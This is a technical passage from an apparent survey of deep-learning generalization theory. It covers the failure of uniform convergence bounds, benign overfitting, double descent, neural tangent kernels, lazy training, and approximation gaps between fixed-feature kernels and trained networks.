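In experiments with 100-dimensional spheres, Bachmann and colleagues eliminated the effect by adding training data or by increasing the output constant. A larger constant also eliminated it in an ordinary network of width 1,000. They conclude that the effect comes from a dataset in which only the distance from the origin matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other data. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from spheres to photographs, but it does not affect the linear theorem.

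Nagarajan and Kolter had conjectured that training finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations specific to the training set. If so, we might remove the fluctuations and apply uniform convergence to the simple part. Bachmann and colleagues tried this by splitting the infinitely wide network into the eigenfunctions of its kernel. The dominant eigenfunction alone classified new points perfectly, but on small samples it still failed on the moved points.

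### Which bounds the argument covers

The linear theorem also holds for the ramp loss, and no choice of margin brings the guarantee below one half. Giving each classifier its own bound, for example one based on its weight norm, does not help either. If that bound must be at least as large as the classifier's gap on every allowed sample, including $S'$, it is near 1 for most trained classifiers. To avoid this in this example, a pointwise bound of the kind a later section examines would have to be one-sided or depend on the training sample.

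PAC-Bayes bounds are in effect two-sided, although they look one-sided, because they start from a limit on the divergence between training and test error, which is large whichever of the two is higher. Nagarajan and Kolter examined two standard ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised classifiers into bounds for a single network. In the linear example, one gives a bound near 1 at best, and the other cannot go below about 0.22, which is not vacuous but is far above the true error. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

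The proof does not rule out a purely one-sided bound, because the classifier has lower error on new data than on $S'$. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, close this gap by also requiring the same class to contain what training produces under two distributions whose signals point in opposite directions. This requirement is reasonable because whoever designs a bound usually doesn't know in advance which way the signal points.

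Their linear problem again mixes a signal direction with many noise directions, and they study classifiers whose smallest training margin is close to the largest possible. Suppose a unit weight vector along the signal gives every training example a margin of 1, while one that only memorises noise gives a margin of 2. The best unit vector combines them in the ratio 1 to 2. Its margin is 2.24, of which 0.45 comes from the signal and 1.79 from memorised noise. On a new example, the memorised noise contributes only a small random amount, so the signal determines the prediction, which is correct.

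Reversing the signal in every training example and training again gives a new classifier. Its margin on the original sample is 1.79 − 0.45 = 1.34, so its error there is zero, but it misclassifies almost every new example from the original distribution. Its test error therefore exceeds its training error by close to 1, so one-sided bounds fail as well, even when restricted to classifiers with no training error.

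Glasgow and colleagues prove that every classifier whose margin is close to the maximum has a tiny test error when the noise is weak enough. But a classifier with half the maximum margin can fail completely. Bounds that improve as a power of the margin can't reflect such a sharp change, and they never fall below a fixed constant for the best classifier in this problem.

They prove similar results for a network with one hidden layer on a problem no linear classifier can solve. The activation function is the ReLU raised to a power strictly between 1 and 2. With the plain ReLU, their theorems no longer give a region where prediction succeeds and uniform convergence fails. Gradient descent on a nonlinear network also may not reach the maximum margin. So the proof shows that a network can generalize without uniform convergence, but leaves open whether practical networks do.

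### Applying uniform convergence to something else

In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with only $K$ weights, which has a small uniform bound. Nagarajan and Kolter say that this bound can't be extended to the original classifier, which is true if the extension must be a two-sided uniform bound. We can still bound the original classifier's test error by separately calculating how often the noise changes a prediction.

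Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this idea into a general method. Write $R$ for test error and $\hat R$ for training error, and choose a surrogate $g$ that resembles the trained classifier $h$ but depends less on the details of the sample. Then

$$R(h)-\hat R(h) = [R(h)-R(g)] + [R(g)-\hat R(g)] + [\hat R(g)-\hat R(h)].$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle bracket. Other arguments handle the rest.

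Their cleanest example uses inputs of $d$ random bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learner is correct on every input except those obtained by reversing every bit of one of its $n$ training inputs. Its test error is therefore at most $n2^{-d}$. But the set of reversed inputs is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the learner is wrong on all of it, so a two-sided bound is again near 1.

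The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. Its expected error on the opposites drops to about $2^{-k}$, while its expected training and test errors stay below $n2^{-d}$. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, discarding 20 bits gives a bound of about 0.014 on the original learner's expected gap.

Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with more features than examples, using the smallest-norm solution fitted to noiseless labels as the surrogate. The method depends on finding a suitable surrogate, and the structure of both examples suggests one. A useful surrogate must discard some but not all of the information about the sample, because keeping all of it gives back the original problem and discarding all of it gives a trivial statement. It is not obvious which information to discard for an image classifier trained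 by gradient descent.

Another option is to keep the original predictor but compare it only with interpolators, meaning predictors with zero training error. This blocks the flipped-noise argument, because the classifier trained on $S$ does not interpolate $S'$. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every $w$ that fits the sample exactly and has length at most $B$ satisfies

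$$\text{expected squared error} \le (1+\text{small term})\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{n},$$

provided that $B$ is at least the length of the true weight vector. The right-hand side is essentially the square of the classical $BR/\sqrt n$.

The leading constant of 1 is essential. The labels contain noise of variance $s^2$, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below $s^2$. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the bound for the smallest-norm interpolator approaches $s^2$, whereas a constant of 2 would leave it at twice the true error. The result explains one case of benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. It also covers other interpolators of nearly minimal norm, which suggests that the good predictions come from low norm rather than some other property of the smallest-norm interpolator.

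This doesn't contradict Glasgow and colleagues, whose counterexample concerns classification error. But the proof by Koehler and colleagues depends on Gaussian inputs and a linear model.

Classical bounds can also work for very wide networks when there are enough data. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and the smallest possible training loss. Suppose that a ReLU network of width $W_0$ classifies the whole distribution with margin at least $c$. Then the test error of any such minimiser of larger width $W$ is at most of order

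$$\frac{W_0}{cW} + \frac{d\,(W_0+c)\sqrt{\ln(4d)}}{c\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Extra width improves this guarantee. A wide network can contain about $W/W_0$ copies of the small one, so its margins can grow in proportion to $W$, as fast as the Rademacher complexity of its class.

The second term is small only when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$, whereas the linear counterexamples have more dimensions than examples. For images of 784 pixels, with $W_0=10$ and $c=1$, that term falls to 1 only at about 600 million examples, even ignoring its unstated constant. Yu and colleagues therefore show that overparameterisation alone does not make uniform convergence fail, but their guarantee is vacuous at the size of MNIST.

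### Two readings

One reading is that the counterexamples ended the attempt to explain deep learning with classical bounds. After the random-label experiments, researchers had turned to bounds based on the norms of trained networks. Those bounds can grow with $n$, and the linear example shows that uniform convergence, the method behind them, can fail even with the best possible choice of class. On this view, a successful theory has to use much more information about the data and the training algorithm than a few norms provide.

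The theorems prove only the narrower reading, that the examples rule out one form of bound and leave others open, including bounds that depend on both the trained classifier and its sample. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed their bad samples only for artificial data, and the proof needs a transformation that preserves the data distribution while making the classifier fail. But the first reading is a fair judgement of the norm-based bounds in the previous two sections, because nearly all of them rest on two-sided uniform convergence.

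Peter Bartlett and Philip Long proved that no bound depending only on the learned predictor and the sample size can be tight for the smallest-norm interpolator in linear regression. Their theorem concerns excess error, the amount by which test error exceeds the noise level. Koehler and colleagues explain that their own bound avoids this limit because it relies on the training error being zero and bounds the gap between test and training error instead of the excess error.

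Michael Gastpar and colleagues have proved further impossibility results, for bounds that ignore the distribution or the learning algorithm. For example, suppose inputs take a million equally likely values and a coin flip decides the true label of each. One learner happens to return the true labelling. Another returns the correct labels on its 1,000 training inputs and flips coins for the rest. In both cases the classifier is a random labelling that fits a random sample, so any number computed from the classifier and the sample has the same distribution for both learners. The first learner has a test error of zero and the second has a test error of about one half. A bound that is valid for the second learner is therefore useless for the first, unless it also uses some assumption about how the labels arise or how the learner chooses its classifier.

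## Sharp theory for linear and kernel models, and why it does not carry over to networks

For a linear model, theorists can often calculate the error of the trained solution up to a constant factor, even when the model has far more parameters than examples and fits noisy labels exactly. The calculations depend on how strongly the features vary in each direction, and hardly at all on the number of parameters. They require the features to stay fixed during training, but a neural network's features generally change.

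### Counting directions instead of parameters

Take a linear model $f_w(x)=\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$. The mean squared difference between two such functions on the training inputs is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\langle w-v,\phi(x_i)\rangle^2=\frac1n(w-v)^\top G\,(w-v),\qquad G=\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top.$$

The weight vectors whose functions lie within ε of $f_w$ therefore fill an ellipsoid around $w$. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of $G$, and the half-axis for the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/\lambda_k}$. If $\lambda_k$ is small enough, this half-axis is longer than $B$, the radius of the ball of allowed weights. Moving the weights in that direction then barely changes the predictions, so a cover does not need more than one point along it.

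The effective dimension counts the remaining directions and weights each one by how finely a cover must divide it. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the formula

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac12\sum_{k:\ \lambda_kB^2\ge n\varepsilon^2/2}\ln\frac{8B^2\lambda_k}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constants 2 and 8 come from splitting the permitted squared error ε² in half. One half allows for the error from dropping the weak directions, and the other for the error from covering the strong ones. We cover the strong directions using the same volume comparison as for the unit ball in the first section.

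Suppose the eigenvalues are $n$, $n/2$, $n/4$ and so on, with $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A direction is active if its eigenvalue is at least $0.005n$, so only the first eight are active. The logarithms start at $\ln 800$ and fall by $\ln 2$ each time, which gives an effective dimension of about 17. If the eigenvalues follow this pattern, a model with eight billion features has the same effective dimension as one with eight. Comparing volumes shows that the metric entropy is at least 8.8, so the formula overstates it by at most a factor of about two.

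The effective dimension depends only mildly on precision and scale. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 gives 15 active directions and an effective dimension of 48. Multiplying $B$ by ten instead gives the same numbers, whereas it would multiply a norm-based bound by ten. But the effective dimension is small entirely because the eigenvalues fall quickly. If 1,000 directions all had eigenvalue $n$, the effective dimension at ε = 0.1 would be about 3,300, and the bound would again amount to counting parameters.

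### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty $\tau\|w\|^2$. As with other kernel methods, we can compute the solution from the kernel values alone. Along the $k$-th eigenvector, the penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient by $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+n\tau)$. This factor is close to 1 for strong directions and close to 0 for weak ones. Adding up the factors gives the effective dimension for ridge regression:

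$$d(\tau)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+n\tau}.$$

For the halving eigenvalues and τ = 0.01, it is about 7.2. If the labels are $\langle w^*,\phi(x)\rangle$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, the expected squared distance from the true function, averaged over the training inputs, is at most

$$\frac{\tau\|w^*\|^2}{4}+\frac{s^2\,d(\tau)}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, and the second is the error from fitting noise. With $\|w^*\|=s=1$ and 10,000 examples, they add up to about 0.003.

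In *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, Bach (2026) works out how the error depends on the smoothness of the true function. For kernels built from sine waves, tuning a single number such as the penalty is enough to learn smoother functions from less data. But if the true function has only first derivatives, the bound on the error of the standard exponential kernel shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so with ten dimensions, halving it takes 2,048 times as much data. Bach notes that no method can improve on this rate without assuming further structure in the function.

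### Double descent

Without a penalty, a linear model with more features than examples has infinitely many exact fits. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest norm. For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, we can calculate this solution's expected error exactly. The table assumes 1,000 examples, noise of variance 1 and a true weight vector of length 1.

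| Features | Error from fitted noise | Error from missed signal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The noise error peaks where the model can only just fit the data. With 1,000 features there is exactly one solution, and its weights are very large because some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample. With more features there are many solutions, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the features. It does the same to the signal, so in this model the total error rises again towards that of always predicting zero. Large models therefore do well only if the signal lies mainly in strong directions, or if the added features help express it.

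Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found a more favourable curve on real data in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They trained linear models on random wave-shaped features of 10,000 MNIST digits. As the number of features grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell below the best any smaller model had reached. The limiting Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features, did better still. This fall, rise and second fall in error is called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989.

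Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smaller norms. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, increasing the number of random ReLU features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm of the exact fit from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. This explanation assumes that small-norm functions suit the problem, which seems true of MNIST.

A similar curve appeared for a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digits. It peaked near 40,000 weights, or about 50 neurons, because fitting ten outputs for each example takes about ten times as many weights as examples. By the same count, fitting ImageNet exactly could take around a billion weights. Many ImageNet networks are smaller than that, so the classical part of the curve may describe them better, even though they have more weights than training images.

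### The case for studying kernels first

In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) argued that the puzzle of how models can fit noise and still predict well is not specific to deep learning. They trained kernel classifiers on six real and two synthetic datasets until the training error was zero or nearly zero. Stopping earlier reduced the test error only slightly, if at all. Classifiers trained with 80% of the labels corrupted still performed well above chance.

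Kernels can also fit random labels. The Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp point where its two inputs coincide, took seven passes through MNIST to fit random labels and four to fit the true ones. The smooth Gaussian kernel took 873 passes for random labels and 20 for the true ones. The two kernels still had very similar test errors, so how easily a kernel fits noise does not seem to determine how well it predicts.

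Norm-based bounds fail here too. On a synthetic problem with two well-separated classes, corrupting 1% of the labels raised the norm of the Gaussian kernel's solution more than tenfold, while the test error stayed near 1%, the lowest possible. Belkin and colleagues also prove that, with label noise, any Gaussian-kernel function that fits all $n$ examples, a constant share of them with a fixed margin, has a norm of at least $Ae^{Bn^{1/d}}$ for some constants $A$ and $B$. They call this growth nearly exponential, which is fair in low dimensions. But for MNIST images, which have $d = 784$ pixels, $n^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.009 to 1.018 as $n$ goes from a thousand to a million, so the measured norms are stronger evidence than the theorem for such data.

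They concluded that theorists should explain kernels before attempting deep networks. A kernel method is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer never changes, and a formula gives its smallest-norm solution directly. There was little reason to expect the existing bounds to explain deep networks if they could not explain this simpler case.

### Benign overfitting

A year later, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, characterised when an exact fit to noisy labels does little harm. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the whole data distribution. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first $k$:

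$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. When $k^*$ is well below $n$, the noise adds an expected error of

$$s^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

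to the smallest-norm exact fit, up to constant factors in both directions. The first term is the usual cost of estimating $k^*$ coefficients. The second is small if far more than $n$ weak directions are available to absorb the noise.

With 1,000 examples, ten directions with eigenvalue 1 and a million directions with eigenvalue 0.00001, $k^*=10$ and $R_{10}$ is a million, so the noise adds about $0.01s^2+0.001s^2$, ignoring constants. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the stored noise has almost no effect on the prediction for a new input. Recovering the signal also requires the sum of the eigenvalues to be small compared with $n$ times the largest one. Here the sum is 20, and $n$ times the largest eigenvalue is 1,000.

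By contrast, each of the halving eigenvalues from earlier equals the sum of all those after it, so $r_k$ is always 2 and never reaches a multiple of $n$. By the theorem, the added error is then at least a constant fraction of the noise variance, however much data we collect. A low effective dimension is excellent for ridge regression, which doesn't have to fit the noise. An exact fit does have to, and a low effective dimension leaves too few directions that can absorb the noise without harming predictions. The two methods therefore need different features, and neither result implies that simply adding parameters will help.

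Benign overfitting is rare when the eigenvalues are a fixed infinite sequence. Eigenvalues proportional to $1/(k\ln^2(k+1))$ allow it, but those proportional to $1/k^{1.1}$ decay too fast. It is much more common in spaces whose dimension is finite but grows faster than $n$, where adding a little independent variation to every feature can be enough to produce it. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) extends the comparison to targets that the model cannot learn. If some small $k$ has $R_k$ much larger than $n$, the exact fit is nearly as good as the best-tuned ridge regression, whether or not either predicts well.

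The theorem leaves the Gaussian-kernel experiments partly unexplained. That kernel's eigenvalues decay almost exponentially, which should make exact fitting harmful. But the proof assumes the features are built from independent components, whereas a kernel's features are all functions of the same input. The experiments also measured classification error, which depends only on the sign of the score and so can stay low even when the squared error is high.

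### The neural tangent kernel

The results above would apply more directly to deep learning if a network behaved like a linear model during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced the kernel that makes this possible. Write θ for all the entries of $A_1,\dots,A_L$ in one list, and $\theta_0$ for their initial values. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\ \theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

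The right-hand side can be a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the change of weights. Its features are the gradients at initialisation, $\phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is their inner product:

$$K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)\rangle.$$

The network $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt W}\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle u_j,x\rangle)$ has one hidden layer, where each $v_j$ is fixed at +1 or −1 and only the $u_j$ are trained. The gradient with respect to $u_j$ is $v_jx/\sqrt W$ if neuron $j$ is active on $x$, and zero otherwise. The kernel is therefore $\langle x,x'\rangle$ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. As the width $W$ grows, this fraction approaches $(\pi-\alpha)/(2\pi)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$. The randomness of the initial weights averages out, so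 the limiting kernel depends only on the architecture and the distribution of those weights.

*On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (Ju, Lin and Shroff, 2021) studies this kernel on inputs of length 1. For one class of target functions, the error of the smallest-norm exact fit keeps falling as neurons are added and levels off at a value that shrinks with more data, whereas with Gaussian features the error climbs back up. In an experiment with 50 points on a circle, the error of the kernel fit closely followed that of a real network trained by gradient descent.

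The frozen features also limit what the model can learn. Without bias terms in the neurons, this kernel can express only a linear function plus an even function, which takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. When Ju and colleagues used a target made of waves with frequencies 3, 5, 7 and 9, the error at every width was higher than that of always predicting zero. Adding bias terms removes this restriction, but they have to be added before training, because training cannot give a kernel new features.

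### When a network stays close to its linearisation

In the network above, changing the output by about 1 requires the hidden weights to move a total distance of about 1. With 10,000 neurons, each neuron's weights move only about 0.01, so very few inputs cross the boundary at which a neuron switches on or off. The gradients therefore barely change, and neither does the kernel. For deep networks, *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the original theorem that, as the widths of all layers go to infinity, the kernel stays at a fixed limit up to any chosen training time. Gradient descent on the network then follows gradient descent on the kernel model. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this replaces a non-convex problem with a convex one.

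Proofs can require enormous widths. For 50 points on a circle, the main theorem of Ju and colleagues applies only to models with about 100 million neurons, although their experiments show similar behaviour in far smaller models.

Whether a network behaves like its linearisation depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model can behave this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant. The paper calls this lazy training. If the constant is 1,000, the original output needs to change only a thousandth as much to fit the same labels. The weights therefore hardly move, so the gradients stay nearly constant.

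Dividing the sum over neurons by $W$ instead of $\sqrt W$ prevents lazy training. A typical neuron must then move by a constant amount to change the output by 1, however many neurons there are, so the features change even at infinite width. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that networks in such non-lazy limits can outperform those in lazy ones.

Whether the tangent kernel stays constant also depends on the form of the output. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) observes that the kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, and proves that many wide networks approach this when their last layer is linear. If we square the output $f$ of such a network, the gradient becomes $2f\nabla f$ and the kernel becomes $4f(x)f(x')K(x,x')$, where $K$ is the original kernel. The new kernel changes whenever the predictions do,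 however wide the network is.

For networks that satisfy these conditions, the linear theory explains why gradient descent reaches zero training error, which of the many exact fits it finds, and how that fit can predict well despite noisy labels. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* also cites experiments in which the linear theory captures the behaviour of real networks in some settings. The link to benign overfitting is weaker. Bartlett and colleagues note that NTK eigenvalues can decay slowly, as their theorem requires, but that NTK features violate its independence assumption. They leave the extension to deep networks open.

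Outside the lazy regime, the linear results serve only as counterexamples to the claim that a model with too many parameters, or one that fits noise, must predict badly. They do not show that a particular image classifier works for the same reasons. Belkin had argued for starting with kernels, but in *Fit without fear* (2021) he wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether they can conclusively explain generalization in networks. Networks that learn their features often predict better than fixed kernels, and a theory of fixed kernels cannot explain that advantage.

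### The bottleneck

The ellipsoid argument at the start of this section fails for networks because it requires the matrix $G$ to be the same for every $w$. Linear models meet this requirement, so one set of strong directions serves the whole class, and we can build the cover from those directions alone.

In a network, the corresponding matrix for layer $i$ is $\sum_j h_{i-1}(x_j)h_{i-1}(x_j)^\top$, where $h_{i-1}(x_j)$ is the output of the layer below on training input $x_j$, so it depends on $A_1,\dots,A_{i-1}$. Li and Xu show that the networks within ε of a given trained network, measured on the training inputs, still include an ellipsoid of weights. Its shape depends on these matrices and on how much the later layers magnify a change. Each trained network may have only a few strong directions, but these directions vary from one network to another.

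A small example shows how much this can increase the effective dimension. Let $f(x)=v\langle u,x\rangle$, where $u$ is a unit vector with 1,000 coordinates and $v$ is a number between −1 and 1. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions, with every eigenvalue equal to $n$. If $u$ is known in advance, the model has one feature and an effective dimension of 3.3 at ε = 0.1. If $u$ is also learned, the class contains every linear function with weights of length at most 1, and its effective dimension is about 3,300. The increase occurs because a cover built before training has to include every possible direction of $u$, even though each trained model uses only one.

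The linear and kernel bottleneck is that classical theory's sharpest results apply only to models whose features do not depend on the learned weights. Each trained network has a small set of directions that describes its neighbourhood well, but the classical proof needs one small set, chosen before seeing the data, that works for every network training might return. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem because their prior must not depend on the training data.

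Lazy training avoids the problem by keeping the features close to their initial values, but this excludes feature learning. Another approach is to train the network on half the data, freeze everything below the last matrix, and refit that matrix on the other half. The features are then fixed with respect to the second half, so the linear theory applies to the refitted model, but not to a network trained on all the data at once. Li and Xu instead keep the trained network and add a term to the bound for covering the possible sets of directions.

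We can also write a network as a kernel method after training it. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) does this by averaging the tangent kernel along the path that the weights take during training. The result covers networks that learn features, but the path depends on the training labels, so the kernel is not fixed before training and the bounds above do not apply. A network that has memorised random labels also has such a kernel, so we cannot infer anything about test error from the existence of one.

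## Theorems and experiments that compare kernels with trained networks

The bottleneck matters because networks can gain by changing their features. Theorems show that a small network can represent or learn some functions that no fixed-feature model of practical size can. On image benchmarks the gap between networks and kernels is smaller, and better kernels have closed much of it. But in one careful comparison of learning curves, the gap widens as the training set grows.

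### How many fixed features a class needs

Suppose that we must choose $m$ features before seeing the target function, and can then combine them linearly in the best possible way. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared this with a network that has one hidden layer of $W$ sigmoid neurons, whose incoming weights can adapt to the target. The functions in the comparison satisfy

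$$\int \|\omega\|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega\le C,$$

where $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$, so strong high-frequency waves make the integral large. On a ball of radius $r$, some network of width $W$ has a mean squared error of at most $(2rC)^2/W$. With $m$ fixed features, the worst function in the class has a squared error of at least order $C^2m^{-2/d}$, whichever features we choose. Halving the network's bound takes twice as many neurons. Halving the fixed-feature bound takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many features, which is 32 times as many in 10 dimensions and about $10^{15}$ times as many in 100.

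The network bound comes from the same random-sampling argument used to cover a layer's outputs, because every function in the class is a weighted average of sigmoid neurons. The lower bound holds because, in high dimensions, the class contains exponentially many orthogonal waves of the same frequency. A fixed set of features has to include nearly all of these waves, while a network needs only the ones in its target.

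Barron's theorem concerns only approximation. It involves no training data, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds suitable weights in polynomial time. The class contains many natural functions, but $C$ can grow exponentially with $d$, in which case the network also needs exponentially many neurons.

*A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025) connects the same limit to covering numbers. The note appeared online in December 2025, but its newest reference dates from 1996. Approximating every function on the cube $[0,1]^d$ with bounded slope to accuracy ε takes at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ fixed features, so the error of the best $m$ features falls only like $m^{-1/d}$. This agrees with Barron's rate, which is for the squared error.

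Their theorem is about linear combinations whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to at most 1. Among the sets $S$ whose combinations produce a given class of functions, it takes the one that needs the fewest balls of radius ε to cover it. That number of balls is, to within one, the number of fixed features needed to approximate the class to accuracy ε. The proof that this many features are enough is short. Replacing each function in $S$ by the nearest ball centre moves it by at most ε. Since the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 1, any combination also moves by at most ε, so the centres can serve as the fixed features.

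For a network with one hidden layer and output weights within this limit, $S$ can be the set of single neurons. A neuron with $d$ inputs and an added constant has $d+1$ parameters, so if its output changes no faster than its parameters do, about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d+1}$ fixed features are enough. With 10 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{11}$ features. Baxter and Bartlett did not prove that this many are needed. The number is so large because it equals the covering number, whereas bounds on the generalization gap depend on the logarithm of a covering number.

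A kernel can have infinitely many features, so the number of features does not determine what it can learn. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the limit to kernel methods, including some neural tangent kernels. For some targets in Barron's class, a kernel model's test error falls only as a small negative power of the training time when $d$ is large. Shallow networks are also this slow when the target can be any function of bounded slope, so their advantage is limited to special targets.

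Researchers disagree about how special Barron's functions are. *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* (2025) argues that they count as smooth under a definition better suited to shallow networks, which would make the fast rate unsurprising. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, object to counting parameters, because the formula $\theta_1\cos(\theta_2\cos\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)$, where the brackets mean rounding down, can approximate any continuous function on $[0,1]$ as closely as we like with only three. When they count bits instead and compare function classes of similar metric entropy, no method fundamentally improves on the classical rates. Both papers help explain why Barron's class is easy for networks, but the class is still hard for fixed features, since Barron's rates for networks and for fixed features apply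 to the same functions.

### A single neuron as the target

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, consider a linear target $\langle w^*,x\rangle$, where $w^*$ has length 1, and features $\langle w_i,x\rangle$ in random directions. With at most $d/2$ features, the best combination almost certainly has a squared error of at least ¼, because $w^*$ lies far from the subspace that the random directions span. A model that could align one $w_i$ with $w^*$ would need only that feature.

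Their main theorem replaces the linear target with one ReLU neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w^*,x\rangle+b^*)$, on Gaussian inputs. The features can be almost any functions drawn from a fixed distribution, such as deep networks with random weights. If $m$ features with coefficients $v_i$ achieve a squared error of 1/50 or less, then with high probability

$$m\,\max_i|v_i|\ \ge\ \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

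for some constant $c>0$. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must therefore be exponential in $d$.

The proof uses a wave built from about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons that all point in the same direction. If the direction is random, the wave has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance, so features with moderate coefficients cannot approximate it. If the features could approximate every neuron in the wave, they could approximate the wave, so at least one neuron must be hard to approximate.

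Gradient methods can train one ReLU neuron to match another on Gaussian inputs, although the existing proofs usually leave out the constant $b^*$. The theorem is therefore a separation in approximation, but it compares fixed features with a network that we can train.

A single neuron is a natural target, but this one has a weight vector of length $d^3$. For $d=100$ the length is a million, and the neuron's mean squared output is about $5\times10^{11}$ when $b^*$ is near zero. An error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. The theorem therefore rules out extremely precise approximation by random features, but it does not rule out a rough fit.

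### Polynomials and the number of examples

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, calculate how much data a kernel needs. Their theorems assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and that the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, so rotating all the inputs together doesn't change the kernel's values. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights has this property at any depth.

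If $n$ is well below $d^k$, no method using such a kernel can do better than the best polynomial of degree $k-1$. Once $n$ is well above $d^k$, kernel ridge regression also learns the degree-$k$ part. With $d=1000$, learning a polynomial of degree 4 with such a kernel therefore takes about $10^{12}$ examples.

The reason is symmetry. A kernel method's prediction is a combination of the $n$ functions $K(x_i,\cdot)$, so it lies in a space of at most $n$ dimensions. On this sphere there are about 42 billion independent functions of degree exactly 4, and a rotation-invariant kernel gives them all the same eigenvalue. It cannot favour the few that appear in the target. (The count is smaller than $10^{12}$ because it grows like $d^4/24$. The theorem determines only the exponent.)

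These limits apply to each target function, not just the worst in a class. The function $x_1^3-3x_1$ depends on one coordinate, but with $d=1000$ a kernel needs about a billion examples to do better than always predicting zero. A similar limit applies to the number of random features when data are unlimited, so Ghorbani and colleagues prove separations in both approximation and sample size.

For the comparison with networks, they use a single neuron with a unit weight vector as the target. Gradient descent on one neuron with the same activation function needs only about $d\log d$ examples, under technical conditions. The kernel retains a fixed error however large a power of $d$ we choose for $n$, though that error can be small. For a ReLU neuron we can calculate it from the neuron's expansion in polynomials:

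| Number of examples | With $d=1000$ | Share of the target's variance the kernel misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between $d$ and $d^2$ | Thousand to million | 27% |
| Between $d^2$ and $d^4$ | Million to trillion | 3.3% |
| Between $d^4$ and $d^6$ | Trillion to $10^{18}$ | 1.4% |

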